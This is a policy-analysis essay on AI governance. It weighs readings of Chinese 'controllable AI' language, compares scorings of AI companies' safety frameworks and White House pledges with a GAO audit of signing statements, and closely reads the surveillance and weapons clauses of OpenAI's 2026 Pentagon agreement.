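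The governance framework supports this reading better. Its first version dates from September 2024, so readers can see what the drafters added a year later, and "prevent loss of control" is much more specific than "controllable". The framework also covers the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Its main weakness as evidence is that it is non-binding guidance from a technical standards committee and a cybersecurity response center, which rank far below the party leadership, the source of the vaguer three-word formula. Godwin and Miller's ranking was meant for foreign crises, but if it applies here even roughly, a speech by Xi that adopted the committee's phrase would be stronger evidence than either text.

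A second reading is that the formula is mostly about political control, so that AI is "controllable" when the state can control what it tells people. The binding rules fit this reading well. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require registration and security assessments for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize society, and providers have to show that their models uphold "core socialist values". The 2025 standard on security requirements lists 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues concede that current rules mainly address content and security harms, though they think the same regulatory mechanisms could be extended to cover catastrophes.

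The third possibility is routine drafting. Officials may repeat the formula because Xi used it, and copy the emergency phases because every emergency plan has them. The age of the formula and the borrowed categories both support this reading. The language of China's industry pledges also supports it, though less strongly. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and a revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues call this a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, and the phrase is too vague to support much more than that.

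More than one of these readings could be true, because different Chinese bodies may hold different positions and express them in the same approved vocabulary. A standards committee could be worried about losing control of AI, while the internet regulator cares mostly about content and a ministry copies from the last plan.

Officials' actions would help distinguish between the possible explanations for their wording better than more wording would. If they are seriously worried about catastrophe, we should expect them to eventually require developers to test whether models can help make biological weapons or copy themselves, and to hold back a model that fails even if its political answers are perfect. If they mainly want political control, we should expect them to approve that model and to refuse or penalize models mostly over content. If the wording is routine, we should expect new phrases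 to appear without new tests, staff or penalties.

The conduct that Zhang and colleagues describe gives limited support to their reading. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on tests of fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from the models. These tests covered a dangerous capability, but a government worried only about ordinary cybercrime would want them too. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication, which has much less to do with ordinary crime or censorship. But it did not publish the results, and a company's decision to run such a test is only indirect evidence about the government. Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require catastrophic risk evaluations. If officials adopted and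 enforced that requirement, it would support their reading far better than another official use of the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable".

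## Scoring safety frameworks and checking conduct against promises

Some researchers grade what AI companies' safety frameworks contain. Others look for evidence that companies have kept a particular promise. Both give each company a percentage score, so people can easily quote a document's grade as if it measured the company's behavior.

### Grading twelve frameworks

The most detailed grading of the documents comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

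For each criterion, a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework never mentions the topic, and 50% means decent information with important gaps. One researcher gave the first scores in three of the groups, and another gave them for governance. Two more then checked whether the scores were consistent across companies. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

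Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to reach.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. This score is 51% in the abstract and 54% in the results, and 54% is correct. The abstract's figure uses 28% for risk analysis, which is OpenAI's own score in that group. Google did better than OpenAI on some of the group's criteria, so the combined score must be higher than 28%. The results give it as 39%, which brings the average of the four groups to 54%.

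So a company could triple the median score using only sentences that some competitor has already published. That makes an omission a little more informative, because a company can't easily claim that nobody could write such a commitment. But some of the best provisions may have been cheap to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for promising annual external audits. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise strict treatment of dangerous models at little cost. (SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall, as the study discloses.)

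A high score shows that a company has made a commitment, but it doesn't measure how good the commitment is. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. The score also doesn't show what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues caution that they may underrate companies with strong practices and thin documents, and overrate companies that write detailed commitments and ignore them. Outsiders can't identify either kind of company without independent audits.

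Other graders use different evidence and rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do and publish elsewhere, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right, because Meta's framework goes into more detail on how a disaster might unfold and Google's relies more on discretionary language.

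### What "may" leaves open

Stelling and colleagues found discretionary language in most frameworks, often about the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. They scored such language lower than firm commitments.

Google's framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. In version 2.0, this argument "will be updated through red-teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and as Google revises its understanding of the threats. In version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The new wording doesn't specify who decides or what finding would make an update necessary. The word "may" also allows Google to skip an update it has deemed necessary.

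xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". But xAI can already shut down its own system whenever it likes, so the sentence adds nothing. The word "unjustifiable" also leaves room for the company to accept a serious risk that it thinks is worth taking.

G42 plans to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", so it could go years without asking anyone and still follow its policy.

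A sentence with a firm verb can be just as open if its condition is vague. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the leading AI companies' industry association, looks at thresholds for uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone trying to build a biological weapon. All of them require the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so a company that promises to stop at "significant uplift" still has to use its own judgement about how much is too much.

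The scores are therefore only a rough guide to how firm a framework is. On the criterion about halting development, Meta got 50% for a clear commitment to stop if its safeguards fail, though the commitment covers only models that meet a narrow condition. xAI also got 50%, for the hedged sentence about shutting down.

The word "may" probably shows little about a company's intentions. Nobody knows yet which precautions will work on future models, so a sincere company has reason to keep its options open. Fines under SB 53 can also reach $1 million per violation, so a careful lawyer would soften the verbs whether or not the company planned to act. An unqualified "will" carries a greater risk of fines, so it is better evidence that a company intends to act than "may" is that it doesn't.

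A change from "will" to "may" should be more informative than a "may" that was always there, but the reason for the change matters. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in the August version xAI wrote only that "we may notify" them. Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils that would review decisions, while version 3.0 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Neither company published a clear justification, although Anthropic did explain a major revision of its own policy in 2026. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned that its first commitment was a poor one or has simply weakened it.

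### Promises that depend on rivals

Some clauses let a company do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI added one in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The line drew criticism at once, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first do four things:

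- confirm that the risks have really changed
- announce the change publicly
- satisfy itself that the change would add little to the danger of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

Meta has a less obvious version. Its strictest threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model may no longer count if a competitor has already released one that could do the same thing.

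Google's February 2025 version went further than either, describing its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. The same passage in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* no longer has that warning. It ends with the statement that Google's measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

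Version 3.0 introduced a new escape clause, so comparing only those two passages could give the false impression that Google no longer had one. Stelling and colleagues found that the new clause lets Google justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds to what competitors have already released. They write that version 2.0 contained no such provision, which is right about that particular argument, though version 2.0 did have the broader warning.

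Tyler Johnston, who graded the companies' policies as they came due in February 2025, objected to Google's warning and to Meta's promise to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "commercially practicable". He argued that a company which promises to do something when it makes business sense has promised nothing, because it decides everything else the same way. He doubted that policies with such disclaimers fulfilled what the companies had promised in Seoul, but thought it was still good for them to state their intentions publicly, partly because governments might later turn those intentions into law.

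The companies have a serious argument. Google says that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless most developers take them. If anyone can already download an unprotected model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second company won't stop many people by making its own model refuse. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

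This argument works best for misuse, where a criminal needs only one unprotected model. It works much less well for a model that might escape human control, because a competitor's dangerous model doesn't make a company's own any safer.

It can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose one company drops a safeguard, and a second drops its own because the added risk is now small. A third then has even more justification for doing the same. Each may be right that its own contribution is small, but together they end up with far weaker protection than they started with. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the offending competitor, but that standard drops whenever the competitor's does.

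Johnston's objection is stronger against Meta's phrase than against OpenAI's clause. Outsiders can see whether a competitor has released a system without safeguards and could notice if OpenAI adjusted its requirements without the promised announcement. But only Meta knows what it considers commercially practicable. OpenAI's clause may not last, though, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

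### Sixteen companies and one pledge

In July 2023, the White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments, ranging from testing their models for dangers to protecting children. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all sixteen companies had kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

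The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise. Leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team discussed and settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the pledge, which is vague enough for two careful readers to differ on whether a company has kept it.

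The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Averages for the individual commitments varied even more:

- **Marking AI-generated audio and images:** 92%. Many companies passed automatically because they make no such models, but the eight that do still averaged about 84%.
- **Sharing information about risks:** 53%. All sixteen had joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.
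- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws:** 34%, with eight companies at zero.
- **Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model:** 17%, with eleven companies at zero.

(The study also gives 22.9% for the last of these, but only 17% fits its count of companies at zero and its top score of two points out of three.)

These scores measure conduct more directly than the framework grades do, but they still depend on documents. A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it got the same zero as a company that broke the promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof. They also have a good reason not to publish detailed accounts of how they guard their models, since these could help a thief.

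A score of zero for restricting access to model weights can be weak evidence that a company leaves access unrestricted. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of companies that restrict access describe this publicly, and that no company that leaves access unrestricted claims to restrict it. Then 70% of companies that restrict access would score zero, as would all of those that don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7. A reader who was 90% sure that a large technology company restricted access would still be 86% sure after seeing the zero. A low score on bug bounties is much stronger evidence of a problem, because a bounty can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

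The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also did something that worked against them. The researchers also could not tell which steps a company would have taken without the pledge. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which companies like to do anyway.

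### Laws the president objected to

Government auditors can ask for documents that outside researchers never see. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked whether agencies were obeying laws that President George W. Bush had signed while objecting to parts of them.

Bush had made the objections, many of them boilerplate, in signing statements, which presidents sometimes issue when they sign a bill. Congress often required agencies to get a committee's approval before spending money in certain ways. Bush relied on a 1983 Supreme Court ruling to hold that such requirements were unconstitutional and that agencies only had to notify the committee. The standard sentence appears in Bush (2005), *Statement on Signing the Transportation, Treasury, Housing and Urban Development* and other spending acts, where the executive branch "shall construe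 as calling solely for notification" the provisions that require approval. GAO found almost identical language in six statements and a similar version in two more.

According to GAO's *Presidential Signing Statements Accompanying the Fiscal Year 2006 Appropriations Acts* (2007), the president had objected to 160 provisions in that year's spending laws. The auditors examined 19 of them and asked the responsible agencies what they had done. Members of Congress then picked ten more provisions from various laws for a follow-up, *Presidential Signing Statements* (2007).

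| Audit | Carried out as written | Not carried out | No action needed yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 (19 provisions) | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| December 2007 (10 provisions) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 5 |

The total comes to 30 because one provision applied to two agencies. In five of these cases, nothing had yet required the agency to act. Agencies failed to carry out the provision in 9 of the other 25, or 36%.

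GAO found that agencies failed to carry out about a third of the provisions it checked, but nobody checked how often they failed to carry out similar provisions to which the president had not objected. If the usual rate is also about a third, the objections changed nothing, and if it is 5%, they may have mattered a great deal. Some of the failures look like ordinary bureaucracy. The Defense Department took 38 days to answer a congressional inquiry instead of 21, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not submit a housing plan because, it said, it did not normally produce such plans. GAO's general counsel, Kepplinger (2008), in *Presidential Signing Statements*, told Congress that the auditors could not conclude that the statements had caused the failures.

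GAO also did not choose the 19 provisions at random. It set aside 31 that would have been hard to check because they were too broad or involved secret information, including all those Bush had objected to as commander in chief. These may be the areas where a president is most likely to insist on getting his way.

How agencies departed from the law is more revealing than how often. The Department of Agriculture moved money without getting the committees' approval but notified them beforehand, as the standard sentence called for. The federal pension insurer also notified the committees without seeking their approval, but only after it had committed the money. Congress had told the border patrol to move its checkpoints near Tucson every seven days, and the border patrol called this an "advisory provision". Bush's objection had also treated such instructions as advisory. These matches suggest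 that officials shared the president's view of the law, but they don't show that anyone learned it from a signing statement. Agencies had had more than twenty years since the Supreme Court's ruling to get used to notifying committees instead of seeking their approval.

Some agencies also did more than Bush required. The State Department consulted Congress before spending money on a new Middle East foundation, even though his statement had described the consultation as called for but not mandatory.

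The provision that gave extra protection to whistleblowers at the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closest to a controlled comparison. Bush had objected to it on the same ground for both agencies. The commission told its staff about the new protection after more than two years, while the department had still not posted the information when GAO asked. Since the law and the objection were the same, something inside the agencies must explain the difference.

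### Does firmer wording go with better conduct?

Eight companies appear in both AI studies. The table gives their framework scores from Stelling and colleagues and their White House scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Framework text | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
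| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two columns rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The data can't prove that companies with stronger frameworks keep their promises better.

With only eight companies, the pattern depends on the extremes. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top of both columns, and NVIDIA and Cohere are at the bottom. There is no relationship among the four in the middle. Only the top six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when Wang and colleagues scored the companies. Members may simply have larger safety teams, which would help them both write a good framework and keep a pledge.

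Both scores also depend on how much a company publishes. A company that writes a lot about its safety work will score well in both studies, whatever its staff do, and a secretive company will score badly.

Much of the conduct also came before the wording that is supposed to predict it. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, but the frameworks promised in Seoul weren't due until February 2025, and Stelling and colleagues scored versions from 2025.

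The framework scores mostly measure how much a document covers and only partly how firm it is, and the White House scores concern a different promise. All sixteen companies had signed nearly the same White House pledge, yet their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Differences in wording can't explain that range. The main difference was that the July 2023 version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", while the September version covered any model that beat the company's own best. The July group had therefore promised less on paper, yet it averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, probably because the July group included most of the leading AI companies.

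Model security allows a slightly fairer comparison, because both studies scored it. Amazon's text was the most detailed, naming particular encryption standards over nearly three pages, and it scored 74%. Microsoft scored 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each. But on the White House pledge, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned two out of three points for security, and the study's totals imply that Amazon earned only one. Amazon's three pages may well describe protections that it already had in 2024 but had not yet written up in one place, so the lower pledge score doesn't show that its security was worse.

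Weak promises are easier to keep, so even with perfect scoring, a count of kept promises would make companies that hedged everything look the most reliable. For example, one part of the White House pledge asked companies to work with others "as appropriate" on ways to label AI-generated content, and at least fourteen of the sixteen companies earned the point for it.

Some firmly worded commitments have not held. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Its draft framework also set specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework of August 2025 left the thresholds out. This is a good reason to distrust xAI's drafts, but one company's record isn't enough to tell whether firm promises generally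 hold up better or worse than vague ones.

A real test would compare what companies did after publishing the same promise, which some had made firmly and others had hedged. The reviewers would need inside access so that they could count unpublished compliance. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews by outsiders, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such reviews could show whether a company had done what it wrote, though not whether its models were safe. Companies with vaguer policies would have to accept them too for a comparison to be possible.

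## Case report: the list of laws in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

Unlike a safety framework, which a company writes alone, a contract needs the agreement of both parties. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models on classified networks. The department had just broken with Anthropic, which wanted contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced the same two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The next day it published two paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

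The two paragraphs are mostly references to existing law. Within days, OpenAI's staff, its critics and an expert on government contracts had drawn quite different conclusions from them.

### The published wording

The first sentence lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI probably didn't choose that phrase. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026, Lawfare) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told officials in January to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The phrase is therefore good evidence of the Pentagon's position, but it shows little about OpenAI's except that the company accepted a term Anthropic had refused.

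Very little is clearly unlawful in national security. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, points out that only a few statutes restrict the military's choice of weapons and none is relevant to AI. Courts have also settled few of the legal questions in this area. A court hearing a contract dispute could decide that an arguably illegal use was in fact illegal, so the lawyer goes too far in concluding that such a use would not breach the contract. Until a court ruled, though, OpenAI would be acting on its own guess about the law.

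The agreement also requires use to be consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) notes that the department decides what its operations require. It says the department could probably write the protocols too, since no established ones exist.

The next sentence contains a promise that the system won't "independently direct autonomous weapons", but it applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites for its testing requirements. According to *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has called "appropriate" a flexible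 term. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the contract may rule out very few of them.

The second paragraph states that any handling of private information in intelligence work "will comply with" five authorities. This is a string citation, because the sentence doesn't explain what most of them add. The table explains what each one adds, based mainly on Laperruque (2026), *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, and Mike Masnick's Techdirt article.

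| Authority | What it restricts | What it permits or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches, often by requiring a warrant | Buying data without a warrant, in the government's view |
| National Security Act of 1947 | Police work by the CIA, and keeping Congress uninformed about intelligence activities | Most methods of surveillance, which it leaves to other laws |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Wiretapping people in the US for intelligence without a special court's order | Collecting foreigners' communications without a warrant, along with those of Americans in contact with them |
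| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Targeting particular Americans without a court order | Keeping Americans' communications that agencies pick up abroad while targeting foreigners |
| Defense Department directives | Intelligence work without a defined foreign purpose, as the contract describes them | Whatever the department allows when it next rewrites them |

Naming the first three adds nothing to "all lawful purposes", because a use that violated them would not be lawful. The former CIA lawyer calls the named statutes "window-dressing" and can think of no reason to include the 1947 act except "gravitas". The order and the directives, by contrast, are instructions within the executive branch. Naming them makes it harder for the Pentagon to argue that breaking one of its own rules is still "lawful" use. But they are the easiest to change, because the president and the department can rewrite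 them without Congress.

The contract then bans "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A U.S. person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident. Masnick points out that all of the National Security Agency's programs have rules, so the agency could deny that any of its monitoring is unconstrained.

The last five words are awkward and can be read in two ways. They may limit the ban to monitoring that the listed authorities already forbid, which would make the ban circular. Or they may only describe the ban as consistent with those authorities, in which case it applies independently of them but covers only unconstrained monitoring. Under either reading, the Pentagon could carry out legal monitoring that follows at least one rule.

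The paragraph ends by excluding domestic law enforcement, "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act generally keeps the military out of police work, but a president can bypass it by invoking the Insurrection Act. As with weapons, the contract bans a use and then permits it wherever the law does.

### What a promise to obey the law adds

A list of laws in a contract can matter even if it forbids nothing new. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that repeating a legal duty in a contract can change who is able to complain about a violation. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the same violation breaches the contract, OpenAI has a complaint of its own, and it says it could terminate the agreement.

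How much this helps depends on the type of agreement. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were "other transactions", which are exempt from the usual contracting rules. Under such agreements, a company has only the remedies it negotiated.

OpenAI didn't disclose which type of agreement it signed in February. The records described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) suggest it was an other transaction, like the 2025 deals, because they include a document dated February 27 among the amendments to those deals. If so, the agreement's unpublished terms on disputes and termination determine how useful the list of laws is to OpenAI.

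### Authorities cited out of habit

Scientists also cite works they don't use. *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (Moravcsik and Murugesan, 1975) classified the references in a sample of physics papers and judged about 40% to be perfunctory, meaning that the paper did not really need them. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) found the same misprints in so many references that people must have been copying references from one another. It estimated that only about a fifth of those who cited a paper had read it. The estimate is rough, because someone can read a paper and still copy the reference from another list.

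OpenAI's excerpt contains an error of this type. It cites the "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act", whose correct name has no "and", and the March amendment cites the "FISA Act", which repeats the word "Act". These slips suggest haste, but they don't show that the drafters were ignorant of the law. Laperruque, who works on surveillance law professionally, also adds the "and" in his own prose.

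The research supports the modest conclusion that the 1947 act's presence on the list is poor evidence that anyone thought about what the act does. It doesn't help determine the legal effect of listing the act. Unlike a physicist who cites a paper without reading it, a party that promises to comply with a statute has to comply with all of it, even if nobody read it.

### OpenAI's reading: today's law, plus safeguards

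OpenAI's announcement states that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. When asked about the words "applicable law", Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, replied that OpenAI "intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

This is unusually direct evidence of what one side meant, and the researchers who studied government bonds had to interview lawyers to get anything like it. But this is much weaker evidence of what the two sides agreed. University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026) quotes a State Department official who wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", and the quoted words don't mention any freeze.

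The published text supports OpenAI in one place, where it cites Directive 3000.09 with the date of a particular version, January 25, 2023. Tillipman thinks this suggests that the contract depends on that version, but does not consider it conclusive. Lawyers often date a directive only to identify it. None of the other authorities has a version date. The years 1947 and 1978 are part of the names of the statutes, and treating them as cut-off dates would exclude decades of amendments, which nobody has proposed.

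Howard and Versweyveld argue that the freeze doesn't exist. They cite United States v. Winstar (1996), which involved savings banks whose agreements required them to follow "all applicable statutes". The Supreme Court read that phrase to include future statutes. They add that lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date write a "freezing clause", and the excerpt doesn't have one.

Those two points are strong. Their broader argument, that a government can't sign away its power to make laws, is less relevant. It applies when a new law forbids something a contract promised, but OpenAI's concern is a new law or policy that permits more. The Pentagon could promise not to use a product in ways that become legal later, and Congress could still pass any law it liked. So the two sides could have agreed to a freeze, but OpenAI has not published any wording that clearly creates one.

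OpenAI also relies on protections outside the list. The models run only in the cloud, engineers with security clearances work with the government, and OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around a model. Tillipman considers the safety stack perhaps the most meaningful protection, because it can block a forbidden use when someone attempts it. But in his memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI hasn't published the clause that would determine what happens if its filters block a lawful use.

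Restricting OpenAI's models to the cloud is weaker protection against fully autonomous weapons than it sounds. OpenAI argues that such a weapon would need a model on the device, but *All Lawful Use* responds that a model in a data center could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do.

### The critics' reading: a list of what is allowed

The critics' main example is purchased data. Data brokers sell records of people's locations, browsing and spending. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who says that US law allows the government to buy such records and doesn't restrict it from analyzing them with AI. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone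 location data in bulk and did not think it needed a warrant. On that view of the law, an agency could comply with everything on the list while using AI to track the movements of millions of Americans.

Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, denied that the agreement permitted bulk analysis of purchased data, and Mulligan said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to do it. Mulligan later told Transformer, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets", but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Neither identified a clause that did so.

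We can infer something about the Pentagon from the absence of such a clause. Masnick quotes a New York Times report that the talks with Anthropic had stalled on this subject, because the Pentagon wanted to analyze commercial bulk data on Americans and Anthropic wanted a binding promise that it wouldn't. The Pentagon's negotiators can hardly have forgotten this a few hours later. OpenAI's negotiators might have missed its importance. According to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, they began work on the deal on a Wednesday, signed it that Friday, and believed that antitrust law prevented them from comparing terms with Anthropic.

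Masnick thinks it far more likely that OpenAI knew exactly what the list allowed and wanted cover. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, was less sure. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, he suggested that either OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake" or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. The list barely helps distinguish between these explanations, because a company looking for cover and a company that trusted the laws would have been about equally likely to cite them.

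Mulligan's career doesn't settle it either. She managed the Obama White House's response to Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency, so she knew how much surveillance these laws had allowed. But Transformer quotes the journalist Timothy Lee's observation that the Obama administration considered most of what Snowden revealed legal and proper. If Mulligan shared that view, she could sincerely believe that the listed laws prevent mass surveillance, because she would not consider those programs mass surveillance.

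### Tillipman's reading: the government interprets the list

Tillipman argues in Lawfare that because the contract defines its limits through legal authorities, the Pentagon decides what those authorities mean when it wants to use the system. OpenAI may disagree, but it will usually learn of the Pentagon's interpretation only afterward, and a dispute could take months or years. This argument does not depend on how permissive the laws are today. Tying the contract to today's version of the laws would not solve the problem, because the Pentagon would interpret that version too.

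Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the Pentagon could follow the list under an interpretation that OpenAI has never seen. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning on how data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. No independent court has ruled on the purchases.

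Of the three readings, the published words best support Tillipman's. OpenAI's reading requires a freezing clause that no outsider has seen, and the critics' reading depends partly on how courts would rule on undecided questions. Tillipman's could still be wrong if an unpublished clause gives OpenAI a say in what counts as lawful. That is less likely given that chief executive Sam Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

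### The amendment of March 2

After protests from employees and users, OpenAI announced two more sentences for the agreement on March 2. Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. OpenAI described the language as additional, so the original paragraphs presumably remain. Both sentences concern surveillance, and the weapons clause did not change.

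The first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws, including the Fourth Amendment", then names the National Security Act and FISA. It bans the system from being "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The list omits Executive Order 12333, which might look like a concession because Masnick had attacked OpenAI for relying on that order.

The new list also omits the Defense Department directives, leaving only the Constitution and two statutes, so a simpler explanation may be that whoever wrote "applicable laws" listed only laws in the strict sense. In any case, the word "including" means the list is not exhaustive, and the original paragraph still names the order. The omission is therefore almost no evidence that the Pentagon gave anything up.

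The change from "unconstrained monitoring" to "intentionally used" matters more. The new ban covers surveillance that follows rules, which the old one arguably didn't. But it covers only intentional use, and agencies have long called the data they collect on Americans while pursuing foreigners "incidental". Laperruque's example is a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought in bulk. If 1% of the users were Americans, the military would have had the locations of nearly a million of them, arguably without intending to track any. The amendment is good evidence that the Pentagon accepted a ban on openly targeting Americans, but weak evidence that it accepted a ban on bulk collection.

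The former CIA lawyer finds the phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" very strange and thinks it almost certainly reflects a wish to monitor undocumented immigrants. The phrase does exclude them, along with temporary visitors, but so did "U.S. persons" in the original. Adding "nationals" can only widen the protection, to a small number of people such as American Samoans who aren't citizens, so someone who wanted to monitor immigrants had no need to add it.

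The second sentence is the most important change. After the stock phrase "For the avoidance of doubt", it states that the department "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

Lawyers use "for the avoidance of doubt" to introduce a clarification, and here it let both sides avoid admitting that anything had changed. OpenAI could maintain that its red line had always covered purchased data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But the original text covered only "private information", which Axios noted would have left purchased data available. The phrase is boilerplate, but the sentence it introduces contains the most specific promise in the published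 terms.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thinks this promise goes beyond current law if both sides act in good faith. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he then imagines how a hostile Pentagon lawyer would get around it. FISA defines surveillance as acquiring communications, so the lawyer would argue that analyzing purchased records isn't surveillance. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something continuous, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York doesn't count as either.

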